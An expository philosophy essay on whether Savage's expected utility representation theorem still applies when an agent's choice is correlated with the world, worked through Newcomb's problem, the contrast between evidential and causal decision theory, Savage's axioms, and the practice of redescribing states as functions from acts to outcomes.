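# Do expected utility representation theorems still apply when an agent's choice is correlated with the world?

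## Newcomb's problem and what a representation theorem proves

Expected utility theory is the prevailing theory of instrumental rationality, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022). An agent following it multiplies the utility of each possible outcome of an option (a number for how much the agent values that outcome) by the outcome's probability, adds up the results, and chooses the option with the highest total. A standard justification for this rule uses representation theorems, which prove that if an agent's preferences obey stated axioms, there is a probability function and a utility function that together give expected utilities ranking the options exactly as the agent does. The statistician Leonard Savage published the best-known one in 1954. It assumes that the state of the world does not depend on what the agent does. Newcomb's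 problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick introduced in 1969 and credited to the physicist William Newcomb, puts that assumption in doubt.

### Two calculations for one choice

An agent faces two boxes. The clear one holds $1,000, and the opaque one holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). A predictor has already forecast the choice and put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it predicted one-boxing, or left the box empty if it predicted two-boxing. The predictor is right 90% of the time, the contents of the boxes can no longer change, and the agent knows all of this.

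| | Opaque box full | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Suppose for simplicity that each dollar is worth one unit of utility. One way to score the options is to ask how likely the opaque box is to be full given that the agent makes a particular choice. Armendt (1986), in *A Foundation for Causal Decision Theory*, works the sums:

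- One-boxing: 0.9 × 1,000,000 + 0.1 × 0 = 900,000
- Two-boxing: 0.1 × 1,001,000 + 0.9 × 1,000 = 101,000

With these prizes, one-boxing scores higher than two-boxing on this method for any predictor accuracy above 50.05%.

The phrase "right 90% of the time" is ambiguous. It could mean that 90% of the people predicted to take one box did so, but the expected utility calculations need the probability of the prediction given the choice. Schmidtz and Wright (2008), in *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory*, credit Isaac Levi with proving that the first figure does not entail the second. Armendt removes the ambiguity by stipulating that the predictor is right about 90% of one-boxers and 90% of two-boxers.

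The other calculation starts from the fact that the opaque box is already full or already empty. Let p be the agent's probability that it is full. Nothing the agent does now can change the contents, so the same p applies to both options:

- One-boxing: 1,000,000p
- Two-boxing: 1,001,000p + 1,000(1 − p) = 1,000,000p + 1,000

Two-boxing is $1,000 better for every p because it pays $1,000 more in each column of the table. Decision theorists call such an option dominant.

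Dominance reasoning can mislead when an act affects how likely the states are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes a student who reasons that studying is wasted effort if he is going to pass the exam, and also if he is going to fail, so he had better not study. Titelbaum's textbook chapter *Decision Theory* gives the case utilities of 18 for passing with study, 20 for passing without, −5 for failing with study and −3 for failing without. Not studying is better by 2 whether he passes or fails, but the argument is bad because studying makes passing more likely. If studying raises the chance of passing from 30% to 80%, for example, its expected utility is 13.4, compared with 3.9 for not studying. So the weights on the states sometimes have to vary with the act. People disagree over Newcomb's problem because they disagree about whether the weights should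 vary when the act is only a sign of the state.

### Evidential and causal decision theory

Evidential decision theory (EDT) weights outcomes by their probability conditional on the act. For an act A and states S₁, S₂, and so on, of which exactly one obtains, its formula is

V(A) = Σᵢ P(Sᵢ | A) · u(A & Sᵢ)

where P(Sᵢ | A) is the probability of A and Sᵢ together divided by the probability of A. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey developed the theory in 1965. V(A) measures what Jeffrey called news value: how welcome it would be to learn that A is true. An agent who follows EDT takes one box, since learning that one has taken one box is very good news about what is in it.

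Causal decision theory (CDT) weights outcomes by what the act would bring about, and holds fixed the probabilities of whatever the act cannot influence. It has several formulations. Robert Stalnaker proposed the earliest in a 1972 letter to David Lewis, and Allan Gibbard and William Harper worked it out:

U(A) = Σᵢ P(A □→ Sᵢ) · u(A & Sᵢ)

Here A □→ Sᵢ means "if the agent were to do A, Sᵢ would obtain". Neither choice affects the contents of the opaque box, so "if I were to take one box, the opaque box would be full" has the same probability as "the opaque box is full", and so does the corresponding conditional for taking both. This gives the calculation with a fixed p.

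Lewis later moved the causal information into the states themselves. His formula is

U(A) = Σᵢ P(Kᵢ) · u(A & Kᵢ)

where each Kᵢ is a dependency hypothesis, a complete proposition about how the things the agent cares about depend causally on what it does. In Newcomb's problem two such hypotheses matter. On one of them the box is full, so that one-boxing would yield $1,000,000 and two-boxing $1,001,000; on the other it is empty. The student's hypotheses would include "I would pass if I studied and fail if I didn't", and this is how the formula gives studying credit for the influence it has. EDT and CDT therefore agree about the exam. They come apart when an act is evidence for a state that it does nothing to produce.

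Philosophers still disagree about which rule is right. One-boxers point out that they get millions and two-boxers get thousands. The usual reply, which goes back at least to Gibbard and Harper, is that the predictor is rewarding irrationality, and that a one-boxer who finds the million would still have done better by taking both boxes. Schmidtz and Wright think much depends on how sure the agent is about the causal structure. They would take both boxes if they knew that their choice did not affect the contents, and one box if they could not rule out some influence. In a 2009 survey of philosophers that Titelbaum cites, 31.4% accepted or leaned towards two-boxing and 21.3% one-boxing. In a 2020 survey, the figures were 39.0% and 31.2%, according to Wikipedia's *Newcomb's problem*.

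The same difficulty arises without a predictor whenever an act and an outcome share a cause. The standard example is the statistician R. A. Fisher's hypothesis about smoking. Suppose, contrary to what we now know, that smoking is harmless and that a gene produces both a taste for cigarettes and lung cancer. In Armendt's version, a smoker values the pleasure of a cigarette at 2 and cancer at −1,000, and the probability of cancer is 0.74 conditional on smoking and 0.26 conditional on refraining. The evidential formula then gives smoking a value of about −738 and refraining a value of about −260. But refraining cannot remove the gene. If the probability of cancer is held fixed, smoking scores 1.8 higher than refraining, which is the increase in the chance of enjoying the cigarette (from 0.05 to 0.95) times its value.

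A prisoner's dilemma between two people who think alike is another case. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but each can treat their own cooperation as a sign that the other is cooperating. When Schmidtz and Wright write out the payoffs with the same two sums of money as Newcomb's problem, one player's table is identical to Newcomb's.

### From preferences to probabilities and utilities

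A representation theorem works in the opposite direction from these calculations, starting with preferences and recovering probabilities and utilities from them.

Savage's framework, now the standard one, uses acts, states and outcomes. An act is an option open to the agent, a state is a way the world may be that determines what each act leads to, and an outcome is what results from an act in a state. Thoma's *Decision Theory* gives the example of choosing between a year on a boat and a year at home. The two states are that the boat is seaworthy and that it is not. The outcomes are life on the boat without storm damage, life on the boat with storm damage, and life as usual. If the states are equally likely and the outcomes are worth 200, 20 and 100 respectively, the boat has an expected utility of 110 and home has 100.

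Now take the numbers away and keep only the agent's ranking. Write x ≽ y when the agent finds x at least as choiceworthy as y. The theorems that Thoma surveys all require this relation to be complete (for any two options, x ≽ y or y ≽ x) and transitive (if x ≽ y and y ≽ z, then x ≽ z). Each adds further axioms of its own, Savage's among them. The existence part of the theorem is then that there are a probability function P and a utility function u such that, for all options x and y,

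x ≽ y if and only if EU(x) ≥ EU(y)

where EU is the expected utility computed from P and u. The uniqueness part concerns how much freedom is left in choosing them. In Savage's theorem and in Armendt's, only one probability function will do, and the utility function is fixed up to positive linear transformation: one may multiply every utility by the same positive number and add a constant, much as one converts Celsius to Fahrenheit. Some other theorems have weaker uniqueness parts. Uniqueness matters because without it there would be no single answer to the question of how probable the agent takes a state to be.

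Bets show how we can derive probabilities from a preference ranking. Suppose someone values every cent equally and will pay up to 30 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if it rains tomorrow. The ticket's expected value is $1 times the probability of rain, so for this person the probability of rain is 0.3. This calculation assumes that we already know what money is worth to them, but a theorem like Savage's cannot assume any utilities at the outset.

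Two exercises in Titelbaum's chapter contain a way round this. Let someone choose between a bet that gives prize x if a coin lands heads and y if it lands tails, and a second bet with the prizes swapped, where they prefer x to y. If they are indifferent between the bets, then

P·u(x) + (1 − P)·u(y) = P·u(y) + (1 − P)·u(x)

and this holds only if P, the probability of heads, is 1/2, whatever the prizes are worth. The coin can now serve to measure utility. If the person is indifferent between getting m for certain and getting a on heads and z on tails, then u(m) lies exactly halfway between u(a) and u(z). Further bets of this kind fill in the utility scale, and with that scale one can go back and find the probability of rain. The axioms of a representation theorem have to ensure, among other things, that all such measurements agree with one another.

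### From the theorem to the norm

So far this is mathematics about rankings, and it contains no advice. The argument that turns it into advice, which the Encyclopedia.com entry *Decision Theory* sets out in similar steps, runs as follows:

1. A rational agent's preferences obey the axioms.
2. Whoever obeys the axioms is representable as maximizing expected utility (the theorem).
3. So a rational agent maximizes expected utility.

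Only the second step can be proved; the first needs a philosophical argument for each axiom. The usual argument for transitivity is the money pump, in which someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A pays a little for each swap and ends up holding what they started with. The inference from "representable as maximizing" to "maximizes" also needs defending, and Meacham and Weisberg (2011) argue in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory* that the theorems alone cannot justify it.

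Those worries would arise even if acts and states were always independent. Correlation between them raises others, which could affect more than one part of the argument.

Correlation between an agent's choice and the world might make the axioms themselves unreasonable. Savage's theory entails that an agent prefers one act to another if its outcome is better in every state. A one-boxer violates this if the states are "full" and "empty", so no fixed probability p that the box is full can represent their preference. Anyone who thinks one-boxing is rational must therefore deny that rational preferences always obey the axioms when applied to those states, but a two-boxer has no such reason to reject them.

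Ahmed, in *Causal Decision Theory is false*, describes two bets on the proposition that yesterday's state of the world was such as to cause Suzie to take Bet 2 now. Bet 1 wins $10 if the proposition is true and loses $1 if it is false. Bet 2 wins $1 if it is true and loses $10 if it is false. Bet 1 is $9 better either way. But if Suzie believes that the past determines her choice, she can be sure that taking Bet 2 will win her $1 and that taking Bet 1 will lose her $1. Ahmed counts this against CDT, which on his reading recommends Bet 1. The simple method of inferring probabilities from bets also fails here, because it assumes that accepting a bet is no evidence about the proposition being bet on.

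The axioms may instead be fine, but the theorem's objects may not fit the problem. Savage's states must not depend on the acts, and Thoma notes that Savage's own remedy was to specify acts and states so that this holds. In Newcomb's problem, this allows rival decision tables. Schmidtz and Wright use the states "the predictor is correct" and "the predictor is mistaken". These have probabilities 0.9 and 0.1 whichever option the agent takes, so the formula with fixed weights now gives $900,000 for one-boxing and $101,000 for two-boxing. A causal decision theorist will object that, with the contents already settled, the agent's choice does influence whether the forecast turns out correct. That may well be right, but the theorem cannot supply this argument about which states are admissible. Titelbaum reports Jeffrey's further worry that an agent might be unable to find any suitable independent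 states.

Finally, a theorem might still apply when the choice is correlated with the world, but not settle which of the two calculations to use. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, James Joyce proved a very general theorem in 1999 that yields either EDT or CDT, depending on how one interprets the probabilities in its expected utility formula. Step 3 of the argument is then ambiguous, because "maximizes expected utility" could mean taking one box or taking both. Having a theorem doesn't settle the dispute either, since both Jeffrey's theory and CDT have one. Armendt, who supplied one for CDT, says that it puts CDT on an equal footing with competitors that already had such foundations, and he looks elsewhere for reasons to think CDT is better.

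## Savage's theorem and where it needs states independent of acts

In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1972, revised from the 1954 edition), Savage introduces his framework with the example of a cook making an omelet. The cook has five good eggs in a bowl and a sixth egg that may be rotten. He can break it into the bowl, break it into a saucer to inspect it, or throw it away. The states are "good" and "rotten". Breaking the egg into the bowl leads to a six-egg omelet if the egg is good, and to no omelet and five wasted eggs if it is rotten.

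Savage defines an act as a function f from the set of states S to the set of outcomes X, where f(s) is the act's outcome in state s. Two acts with the same outcome in every state are therefore the same act.

The axioms apply to every function from states to outcomes, whether or not anybody could carry it out. The omelet table has two states and six different outcomes, so there are 6 × 6 = 36 such functions, and the cook can perform only three of them. One of the other 33 produces a six-egg omelet even if the sixth egg is rotten. Bradley (2015), in *Decision Theory with a Human Face*, treats the inclusion of all these functions as a separate assumption, the "rectangular field", and lists it as P0, ahead of Savage's seven official axioms.

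### The axioms

**P1 (ordering).** The preference relation ≽ is complete and transitive over all acts.

**P2 (the sure-thing principle).** Savage motivates it with a businessman who is thinking of buying a property and believes that the next presidential election matters to the purchase. He finds that he would buy if he knew the Republican was going to win, and that he would also buy if he knew the Democrat was going to win, so he buys. Savage could not use the principle as an axiom in this form, because it mentions what someone would prefer if they knew something, and his framework contains only preferences between acts. P2 therefore concerns acts that share their outcomes outside some event E, where an event is a set of states. It requires the shared outcomes to make no difference:

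[f on E, h elsewhere] ≽ [g on E, h elsewhere] if and only if [f on E, h′ elsewhere] ≽ [g on E, h′ elsewhere]

*On rereading Savage* (2021) points out that the businessman compares only two acts while P2 relates four, and that his reasoning is really an example of dominance. A race between three horses illustrates P2 better:

| | A wins | B wins | C wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | $10 | $0 | $0 |
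| Bet 2 | $0 | $10 | $0 |
| Bet 3 | $10 | $0 | $50 |
| Bet 4 | $0 | $10 | $50 |

Bets 1 and 2 pay the same if C wins, and so do Bets 3 and 4. Under P2, anyone who prefers Bet 2 to Bet 1 must also prefer Bet 4 to Bet 3. Savage can now define "f ≽ g given E" without mentioning what the agent knows. It means that the agent weakly prefers f to g once both are changed, only outside E, so that they agree there. P2 guarantees that this preference does not depend on how they are changed.

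The best-known objection to P2 comes from the economist Maurice Allais. In Bradley's version, someone draws one of 100 tickets. Many people prefer a certain $1 million to a gamble that pays nothing on ticket 1, $5 million on tickets 2 to 10 and $1 million on the rest. But if tickets 11 to 100 pay nothing under either option, many of the same people switch to the gamble. P2 forbids the switch. In defence of P2, Bradley suggests that the description of the outcome should include the regret of ending up with nothing after turning down a certain million. The draw is independent of the choice, so Allais's objection differs from the one a one-boxer would raise.

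**P3 (state independence).** A constant act has the same outcome in every state, and Savage says that an agent prefers outcome x to outcome y when they prefer the constant act yielding x to the constant act yielding y. He calls an event null if the agent is indifferent between any two acts that differ only there, which amounts to treating the event as virtually impossible. P3 then requires that, for every event E that is not null,

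x ≽ y given E if and only if x ≽ y

So learning that E has happened can neither reverse a preference between outcomes nor reduce it to indifference. For this to hold, an outcome has to include whatever would make its value depend on the state. Someone shopping for a picnic may prefer a bathing suit to a tennis racket, and reverse the preference on learning that there will be no water nearby. Savage replies that owning a bathing suit is not an outcome in his sense. The outcomes are things like a refreshing swim with friends, or sitting on a beach with a new racket while one's friends swim. Bradley concludes that P3 is better read as a rule for describing outcomes than as a requirement of rationality, which seems right.

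### From bets to a probability and a utility

The remaining axioms are easiest to follow in the order in which Savage uses them. To find out what someone believes, he looks at where they would rather place a prize. Suppose a person is about to open a brown egg and a white egg, and we offer them a dollar if the egg they pick turns out to be good. If they pick the brown one, they consider it the more likely to be good. In general, event A is at least as likely as event B for an agent if, where x is better than y,

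[x on A, y elsewhere] ≽ [x on B, y elsewhere]

**P4** requires this likelihood ordering to stay the same whatever the prizes, so an agent who would rather bet on one egg than another for a dollar would do the same for a penny. **P5** requires the agent to prefer at least one outcome to another, since otherwise the agent would have no reason to prefer one bet to another.

The ordering already behaves much like a probability. If an event D overlaps neither A nor B, then A is at least as likely as B if and only if "A or D" is at least as likely as "B or D". This follows from P2, because adding D to both bets changes only outcomes they share. But as *Great Expectations. Part I* points out, P1 to P5 do not yet give a unique expected utility representation.

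**P6** closes the gap. Suppose an agent prefers f to g, and let x be any outcome. P6 requires that one can divide the states into finitely many events, each so unlikely that replacing the outcome of f or of g with x on any one of them leaves the preference unchanged. Savage justifies this by imagining a coin tossed many times. If the states also specify how each toss lands, every possible sequence of heads and tails is improbable enough.

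P6 lets us divide the set of states into n nearly equally likely events, for arbitrarily large n. We can then measure the probability of B by counting how many of these events we can combine without their union becoming more likely than B. If the count is 300 out of 1,000, Savage's proof puts P(B) between 0.299 and 0.302, and a larger n narrows the range. Exactly one probability function fits all of these measurements.

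Utilities come last. Savage proves that an agent must be indifferent between two acts that give the same probabilities to the same finite list of outcomes. Acts therefore work like lottery tickets, and he can borrow the method of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. Give a good outcome utility 1 and a bad one utility 0. An outcome in between has utility p if the agent is indifferent between it and a lottery with probability p of the good outcome and 1 − p of the bad one. **P7** extends the result to acts with infinitely many possible outcomes. It requires that if f is at least as good as every outcome g could have, then f ≽ g, and that if f is at most as good as every such outcome, then g ≽ f. (The same has to hold given any event.)

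For an agent who obeys P1 to P7, the representation then takes this form for all acts f and g:

f ≽ g if and only if Σₛ P(s) · u(f(s)) ≥ Σₛ P(s) · u(g(s))

P6 in fact forces the set of states to be infinite, so strictly speaking the sums should be integrals.

Baccelli (2021), in *Expected Utility in 3D*, calls the standard uniqueness clause (one P, and one u apart from its scale) correct but significantly incomplete. P is unique only among representations in which an outcome has the same utility in every state and the probabilities are the same for every act. Suppose someone thinks illness is 20% likely, and any extra sum of money is worth twice as much to them when they are ill. They weight bets on illness by 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 and bets on health by 0.8 × 1 = 0.8. If we assume that money has the same utility in both states, we will infer from these preferences that they think illness is one-third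 likely. Savage found a version of this problem himself when discussing "small worlds", his term for simplified decision tables. Preferences on such a table can obey all seven axioms and still yield a probability that differs from the agent's own.

### One probability for every act

Savage's theorem uses a single probability function P for all acts, so a state has the same weight whether the agent does f or g. Chai, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Reconciling Savage's and Luce's modeling of uncertainty*, call it a crucial assumption of Savage's model that the decision maker has no influence on which state is true. Bradley makes the stronger claim that the states must be both causally and probabilistically independent of the act. Neither condition is listed among P1 to P7, but someone whose probabilities vary with the act will generally violate one of the axioms.

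The horse race shows how this happens. Suppose the jockeys respond to your betting. If you take Bet 1 or Bet 3, horses A, B and C win with probabilities 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5. If you take Bet 2 or Bet 4, the probabilities are 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1. The expected winnings are then:

- Bet 1: 0.3 × 10 = $3
- Bet 2: 0.6 × 10 = $6
- Bet 3: 0.3 × 10 + 0.5 × 50 = $28
- Bet 4: 0.6 × 10 + 0.1 × 50 = $11

Anyone who wants more money should prefer Bet 2 to Bet 1 and Bet 3 to Bet 4, but P2 rules out this combination. Bets 3 and 4 both pay $50 if horse C wins, and the shared payoff still matters because Bet 3 makes C more likely to win.

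Now suppose instead that somebody predicted your bet and fixed the race last night, so your choice is evidence about the winner but doesn't affect it. A follower of EDT uses the same numbers as before and violates P2 again. A follower of CDT satisfies P2 because they give each horse one probability for all four bets.

Savage's definition of an act has the same effect. Suppose Newcomb's problem has two buttons, each of which opens the opaque box and leaves the clear one shut. The predictor put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it foresaw that the agent would press the left button, and otherwise left it empty. Both buttons pay $1,000,000 if the box is full and nothing if it is empty, so they are the same function from states to outcomes and, for Savage, the same act. A follower of EDT much prefers the left button but cannot express this preference in Savage's framework. If pressing the left button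 actually filled the box, everyone would prefer it, and the framework would leave out that preference too. Bradley notes more generally that two actions could have the same possible outcomes while one makes the better outcomes more probable. He argues that P2 is compelling in Savage's framework only because acts there are nothing but lists of outcomes.

### Newcomb's problem on two tables

Take first the table whose states are "full" and "empty". Call the agent's options One and Both, and add a third act, Hybrid, that the predictor does not offer:

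| | Full | Empty |
|---|---|---|
| One | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Hybrid | $1,001,000 | $0 |
| Both | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Assume that the agent prefers more money to less, and that neither state is null. Savage's axioms then require a preference for Both over One:

1. One and Hybrid differ only if the box is full. The agent prefers $1,001,000 to $1,000,000, so by P3 they also prefer it given "full". By P2, which makes preference given an event well defined, they prefer Hybrid to One.
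2. Hybrid and Both differ only if the box is empty. The agent prefers $1,000 to nothing, so by P3 and P2 again they prefer Both to Hybrid.
3. By P1, preference is transitive, so they prefer Both to One.

If the agent is certain that the box is full, or certain that it is empty, one of the first two steps yields only indifference, but the conclusion still follows from the other. With more states, the same argument takes more steps. Savage proves in general that one act is at least as good as another if its outcomes are at least as good in every state, and strictly better if it also has a better outcome on some event that is not null. He notes that, given P1 and P2, this result is logically equivalent to P3.

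A one-boxer must therefore give up P1, P2 or P3 on this table. Where the argument fails for them depends on q, the probability that the box is full if the agent chooses Hybrid. Hybrid has an evidential expected value of $1,001,000q, compared with $900,000 for One and $101,000 for Both when the predictor is 90% accurate. Step 1 then requires q to be above about 0.899 and step 2 requires it to be below about 0.101, so at least one step fails whatever q is. Step 2 fails if the predictor treats Hybrid as a kind of one-boxing, and step 1 fails if it treats Hybrid as a kind of two-boxing.

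The businessman's reasoning also fails for the one-boxer. A follower of EDT would take both boxes if they learned that the opaque box was full or if they learned that it was empty, but they take only the opaque box when they don't know which is true.

Some two-boxers do not rely on the standard dominance argument. Spencer and Wells, in *Why Take Both Boxes?*, offer counterexamples to the causal dominance principle that argument uses, and defend two-boxing on other grounds.

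Now let the states be "right" and "wrong", according to whether the predictor has forecast the choice correctly:

| | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| One | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Both | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |

Neither option dominates. If r is the probability of "right", One has the higher expected value whenever r is above 0.5005, the same threshold as in the evidential calculation. The one-boxer who violated the axioms before can now satisfy all of them, with r = 0.9.

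On this table, a two-boxer's preference for Both over One fits the formula only if r is below 0.5005. But most two-boxers accept that the predictor is usually right, and would presumably take a separate bet on its being right at odds reflecting 90%. No single r fits both preferences. So each side can obey Savage's axioms on one of the tables but will have trouble obeying them on the other.

The theorem requires of a table only that an act and a state together fix the outcome. Both tables meet this requirement, so the theorem doesn't determine which one to use. Savage wrote that people have to cut large decisions down to manageable ones, but he admitted, "I am unable to formulate criteria for selecting these small worlds". He thought selecting them might be a matter of judgement and experience.

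Bradley's double condition, which requires Savage's states to be both probabilistically and causally independent of the acts, does not settle which table to use either, because it rules out both. "Full" and "empty" fail the probabilistic requirement, and "right" and "wrong" fail the causal one, for the reason causal decision theorists give.

### Acts that nobody could perform

The derivation needs Hybrid, even though the agent in Newcomb's problem cannot choose it. The full/empty table has two states and four different sums of money, so Savage requires the agent to rank 4 × 4 = 16 acts, only two of which they can perform. *Qualitative Decision Theory with Sugeno Integrals* (2013) singles out two families of acts as crucial. Constant acts reveal how the agent ranks the outcomes, and acts with just two outcomes reveal how likely the agent finds the events. The derivation also needs hybrids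 to change one outcome at a time.

Many of these acts are peculiar even when the states do not depend on the agent's choice. P3 requires outcomes to be described in enough detail that their value does not depend on the state. Bradley's example is life insurance, where the outcome has to be something like "the policy pays out and I am dead". The rectangular field then contains a constant act with this outcome in every state, including those where I am alive. The economist Robert Aumann raised an objection of this kind in a 1971 letter to Savage. Savage answered that such acts serve "something like construction lines in geometry", and that they need not be available for us to say whether they would be attractive. Bradley thinks this underestimates the problem, because it is hard to see how anyone could have a reasonable preference about an act that makes them dead in a state where they are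 alive.

*A Savage-Like Axiomatization for Nonstandard Expected Utility* (2017) gives another defense of the larger set of acts, arguing that adding hypothetical options is not restrictive because it need not change the agent's preferences among the original ones. That is true of many decisions, but not of the one-boxer's. If a one-boxer prefers more money to less, no ranking of all 16 acts on the full/empty table obeys P1 to P3 and keeps One above Both.

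Savage's comparison of imaginary acts to construction lines works best when introducing the act changes nothing else in the decision problem. I can consider whether I would like a six-egg omelet regardless of the state of the sixth egg without making that egg any more likely to be rotten. But to evaluate Hybrid, a follower of EDT needs to know what the predictor does about people who choose it, and the function "$1,001,000 if full, $0 if empty" does not specify this. Someone who thinks only causal influence matters does not need to know, and can treat Hybrid as a harmless fiction.

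The difficulty is greatest when the state is itself a fact about what the agent does. In Suzie's case, she is certain that she will take Bet 2 if the past causes her to, and Bet 1 if it does not. Two of the four cells in her table therefore describe things she thinks cannot happen, and Bet 1 dominates only because of the payoffs in those cells.

Savage came close to the same problem with one of his own examples. He lists the entire past, present and future history of the universe among the things a person might be uncertain about, and he was tempted to use all such possible histories as the set of states once and for all. He worried mainly that the idea is vague. But a complete history also includes the agent's choice, so most functions from these histories to outcomes would assign an outcome of doing one thing to a history in which the agent does another.

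### The defence that the table must be well posed

The usual defence of Savage is that his axioms apply only to a well-posed decision table. Chai and colleagues make this defence when they discuss a smoker who reasons like the student who argues against studying. Because smoking affects whether one gets lung cancer, they conclude that neither Savage's model nor the dominance principle can be used with "lung cancer" and "no lung cancer" as the states. Bradley likewise holds that expected utility theory is inapplicable, rather than false, when a decision does not fit the required form. On this view, a one-boxer who rejects the full/empty table as badly posed has not violated Savage's axioms.

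This is a reasonable defence of the axioms, but it leaves open what makes a table well posed. If causal independence is enough, the full/empty table qualifies, and the axioms rule out one-boxing. If probabilistic independence is enough, the right/wrong table qualifies, and one-boxing is permitted. So the theorem can support a verdict on Newcomb's problem only after we settle the question on which EDT and CDT disagree.

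This weakens Savage's project. According to Joyce (1999), in *Savage's Theory*, Savage took his axioms to be norms that one could justify without already being committed to maximizing expected utility. They may still be justifiable that way, but one can't apply them to a correlated choice without first deciding what kind of independence matters, and that decision largely settles which kind of expected utility to maximize.

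The defence also makes it harder to infer beliefs from preferences, which was the theorem's other attraction. Someone who prefers Bet 2 to Bet 1 and Bet 3 to Bet 4 may be confused or may think the jockeys are watching. Their ranking of the bets is the same either way, so an observer must already know something about their beliefs before using the theorem to infer them.

In *Savage Revisited*, Shafer (1986) takes a more modest view of the theory, which fits these cases well. He treats an expected utility analysis as an argument by analogy that compares a decision to a gambler's in a pure game of chance, and the analogy may or may not be good. A gambler's bet neither affects where a roulette wheel stops nor provides evidence about it. In Newcomb's problem, the agent's choice also can't change what is in the box, but it is evidence about what is there.

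How often the analogy holds in practice depends on whether we can find states that the agent's choice does not affect. Chai and colleagues think such states are hard to find even in everyday cases with no predictor, such as whether you will pass an exam next week or whether your new company will survive its first year.

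## Redescribing the states so that acts do not affect them

The usual repair for a table whose states depend on the acts is to use new states that specify what each act would lead to. The student who is deciding whether to study can drop "pass" and "fail" and use four states instead:

| State | Study | Don't study | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would pass either way | 18 | 20 | 0.3 |
| Would pass only by studying | 18 | −3 | 0.5 |
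| Would pass only by not studying | −5 | 20 | 0 |
| Would fail either way | −5 | −3 | 0.2 |

These probabilities are one way to fit an 80% chance of passing with study and a 30% chance without. Not studying is no longer better in every row. Using one probability for each state, Savage's formula gives studying 13.4 and not studying 3.9, the same totals as when the probability of passing varied with the act. Studying can cause the student to pass, but it can't affect whether they would pass if they studied.

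Schipper (2016), in *A Note on States and Acts in Theories of Decision under Uncertainty*, argues that any single-person decision under uncertainty can be put in this form by taking the states to be all the functions from acts to outcomes. He traces this construction to Jeffrey by way of Gibbard and Harper. We can call the things the agent can actually do "options", and Savage's functions from states to outcomes "Savage acts".

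### Sixteen states for Newcomb's problem

Newcomb's problem has two options and four possible payoffs, so there are 4 × 4 = 16 functions from options to payoffs. With 16 states there are 4¹⁶ Savage acts, or 4,294,967,296, and the agent can perform two of them. (To satisfy P6, the agent would have to subdivide these 16 states further, for example by the results of endless coin tosses.)

The rules of the game eliminate 12 of the 16 states, because one-boxing can yield only $1,000,000 or nothing and two-boxing only $1,001,000 or $1,000. The remaining four are the columns of the two rival tables for Newcomb's problem, now side by side:

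| State | Take one box | Take both boxes | Probability, causal reading | Probability, backtracking reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 | p | 0 |
| Empty | $0 | $1,000 | 1 − p | 0 |
| Right | $1,000,000 | $1,000 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Wrong | $0 | $1,001,000 | 0 | 0.1 |

The last two columns differ because "if I took both boxes" is ambiguous. Suppose the opaque box is full and the agent is about to take only that box. On the causal reading, we hold the past fixed, so the agent would get $1,001,000 by taking both. On a backtracking reading, we reason from the imagined choice back to what must have led to it. The predictor would have foreseen that choice and left the box empty, so the agent would get $1,000. The causal reading keeps the functions for "full" and "empty". The backtracking reading keeps the functions for "right" and "wrong" if we assume that a predictor who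 is right about one choice would also have been right about the other.

Only two numbers matter for comparing the options. Let a be the probability that one-boxing would yield $1,000,000, and b the probability that two-boxing would yield $1,001,000. Then:

- One-boxing: 1,000,000a
- Two-boxing: 1,001,000b + 1,000(1 − b) = 1,000,000b + 1,000

One-boxing has the higher expected utility exactly when a exceeds b by more than 0.001. On the causal reading, a and b are equal because each is the probability that the box is full. On the backtracking reading, a is 0.9 and b is 0.1.

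Neither option dominates when all four rows are in the table, so the construction alone does not settle the choice. A one-boxer can obey Savage's axioms by giving enough weight to "right", and a two-boxer can by giving weight only to "full" and "empty". But the construction may not help an evidentialist who rejects the backtracking reading. They agree that they would get $1,000 more by taking both boxes, but still take only one. If P has to be their probability for what each option would cause, they still violate the axioms.

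Schipper shows that similar freedom exists without a predictor, using a puzzle that Daniel Ellsberg published in 1961. An urn contains 30 red balls and 60 that are green or blue in an unknown proportion. It seems reasonable to prefer a $100 bet on red to one on green, but a bet on "green or blue" to one on "red or blue". P2 forbids this combination, because the two bets in each pair pay the same if the ball is blue. Each of the four bets can win or lose, so there are 2⁴ = 16 functions from bets to payoffs, which can serve as states. In one of them, only the bets on red and on "green or blue" win. Suppose the person assumes 30 balls of each colour and gives this function the weight of one extra ball. The expected winnings are then about $34 for red and $33 for green, and about $67 for "green or blue" and $66 for "red or blue", so the forbidden preferences maximize expected winnings. An observer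 who sees only the choices can't tell which set of states the person had in mind.

The new states also make Savage's imaginary acts harder to understand. Schipper calls an act incoherent if it assigns to some state an outcome that no option would produce in that state. With two options and two payoffs, there are four states and 16 Savage acts, of which only four are coherent. In Newcomb's problem, the two options have different payoffs in 12 of the 16 states and the same payoff in the other four, so 2¹² = 4,096 Savage acts are coherent, or about one in a million. The constant acts that Savage needs for ranking outcomes are also incoherent, since an act that always pays $1,000,000 must pay it in states where neither option would.

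Schipper considers three remedies and finds none of them satisfactory. The first is to keep only the states in which every payoff results from some option. In Newcomb's problem this leaves no states, because two options cannot produce four payoffs. The second is to rank only the coherent acts, but choices among so few acts reveal much less about what the agent believes. The third is to allow incoherent acts, which Schipper compares to contracts that contradict themselves, but then it is unclear what choosing one would mean. Adding more options doesn't remove the difficulty either. If the predictor offered Hybrid as a third option, there would be 4³ = 64 states and new incoherent acts.

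### Counterfactual states and dependency hypotheses

Causal decision theorists adopt the causal reading. Gibbard and Harper (1978), in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, build their theory on conditionals read in this way. They count a state S as causally independent of the choice between A and B if and only if

(A □→ S) ↔ (B □→ S)

that is, S would hold if the agent did A just in case it would hold if they did B. On their reading of the conditionals, "full" meets this condition and "right" does not. But the condition leaves the reading open, and Dorst, in *Counterfactuals and Causal Decision Theory*, argues that on another plausible reading their theory agrees with EDT.

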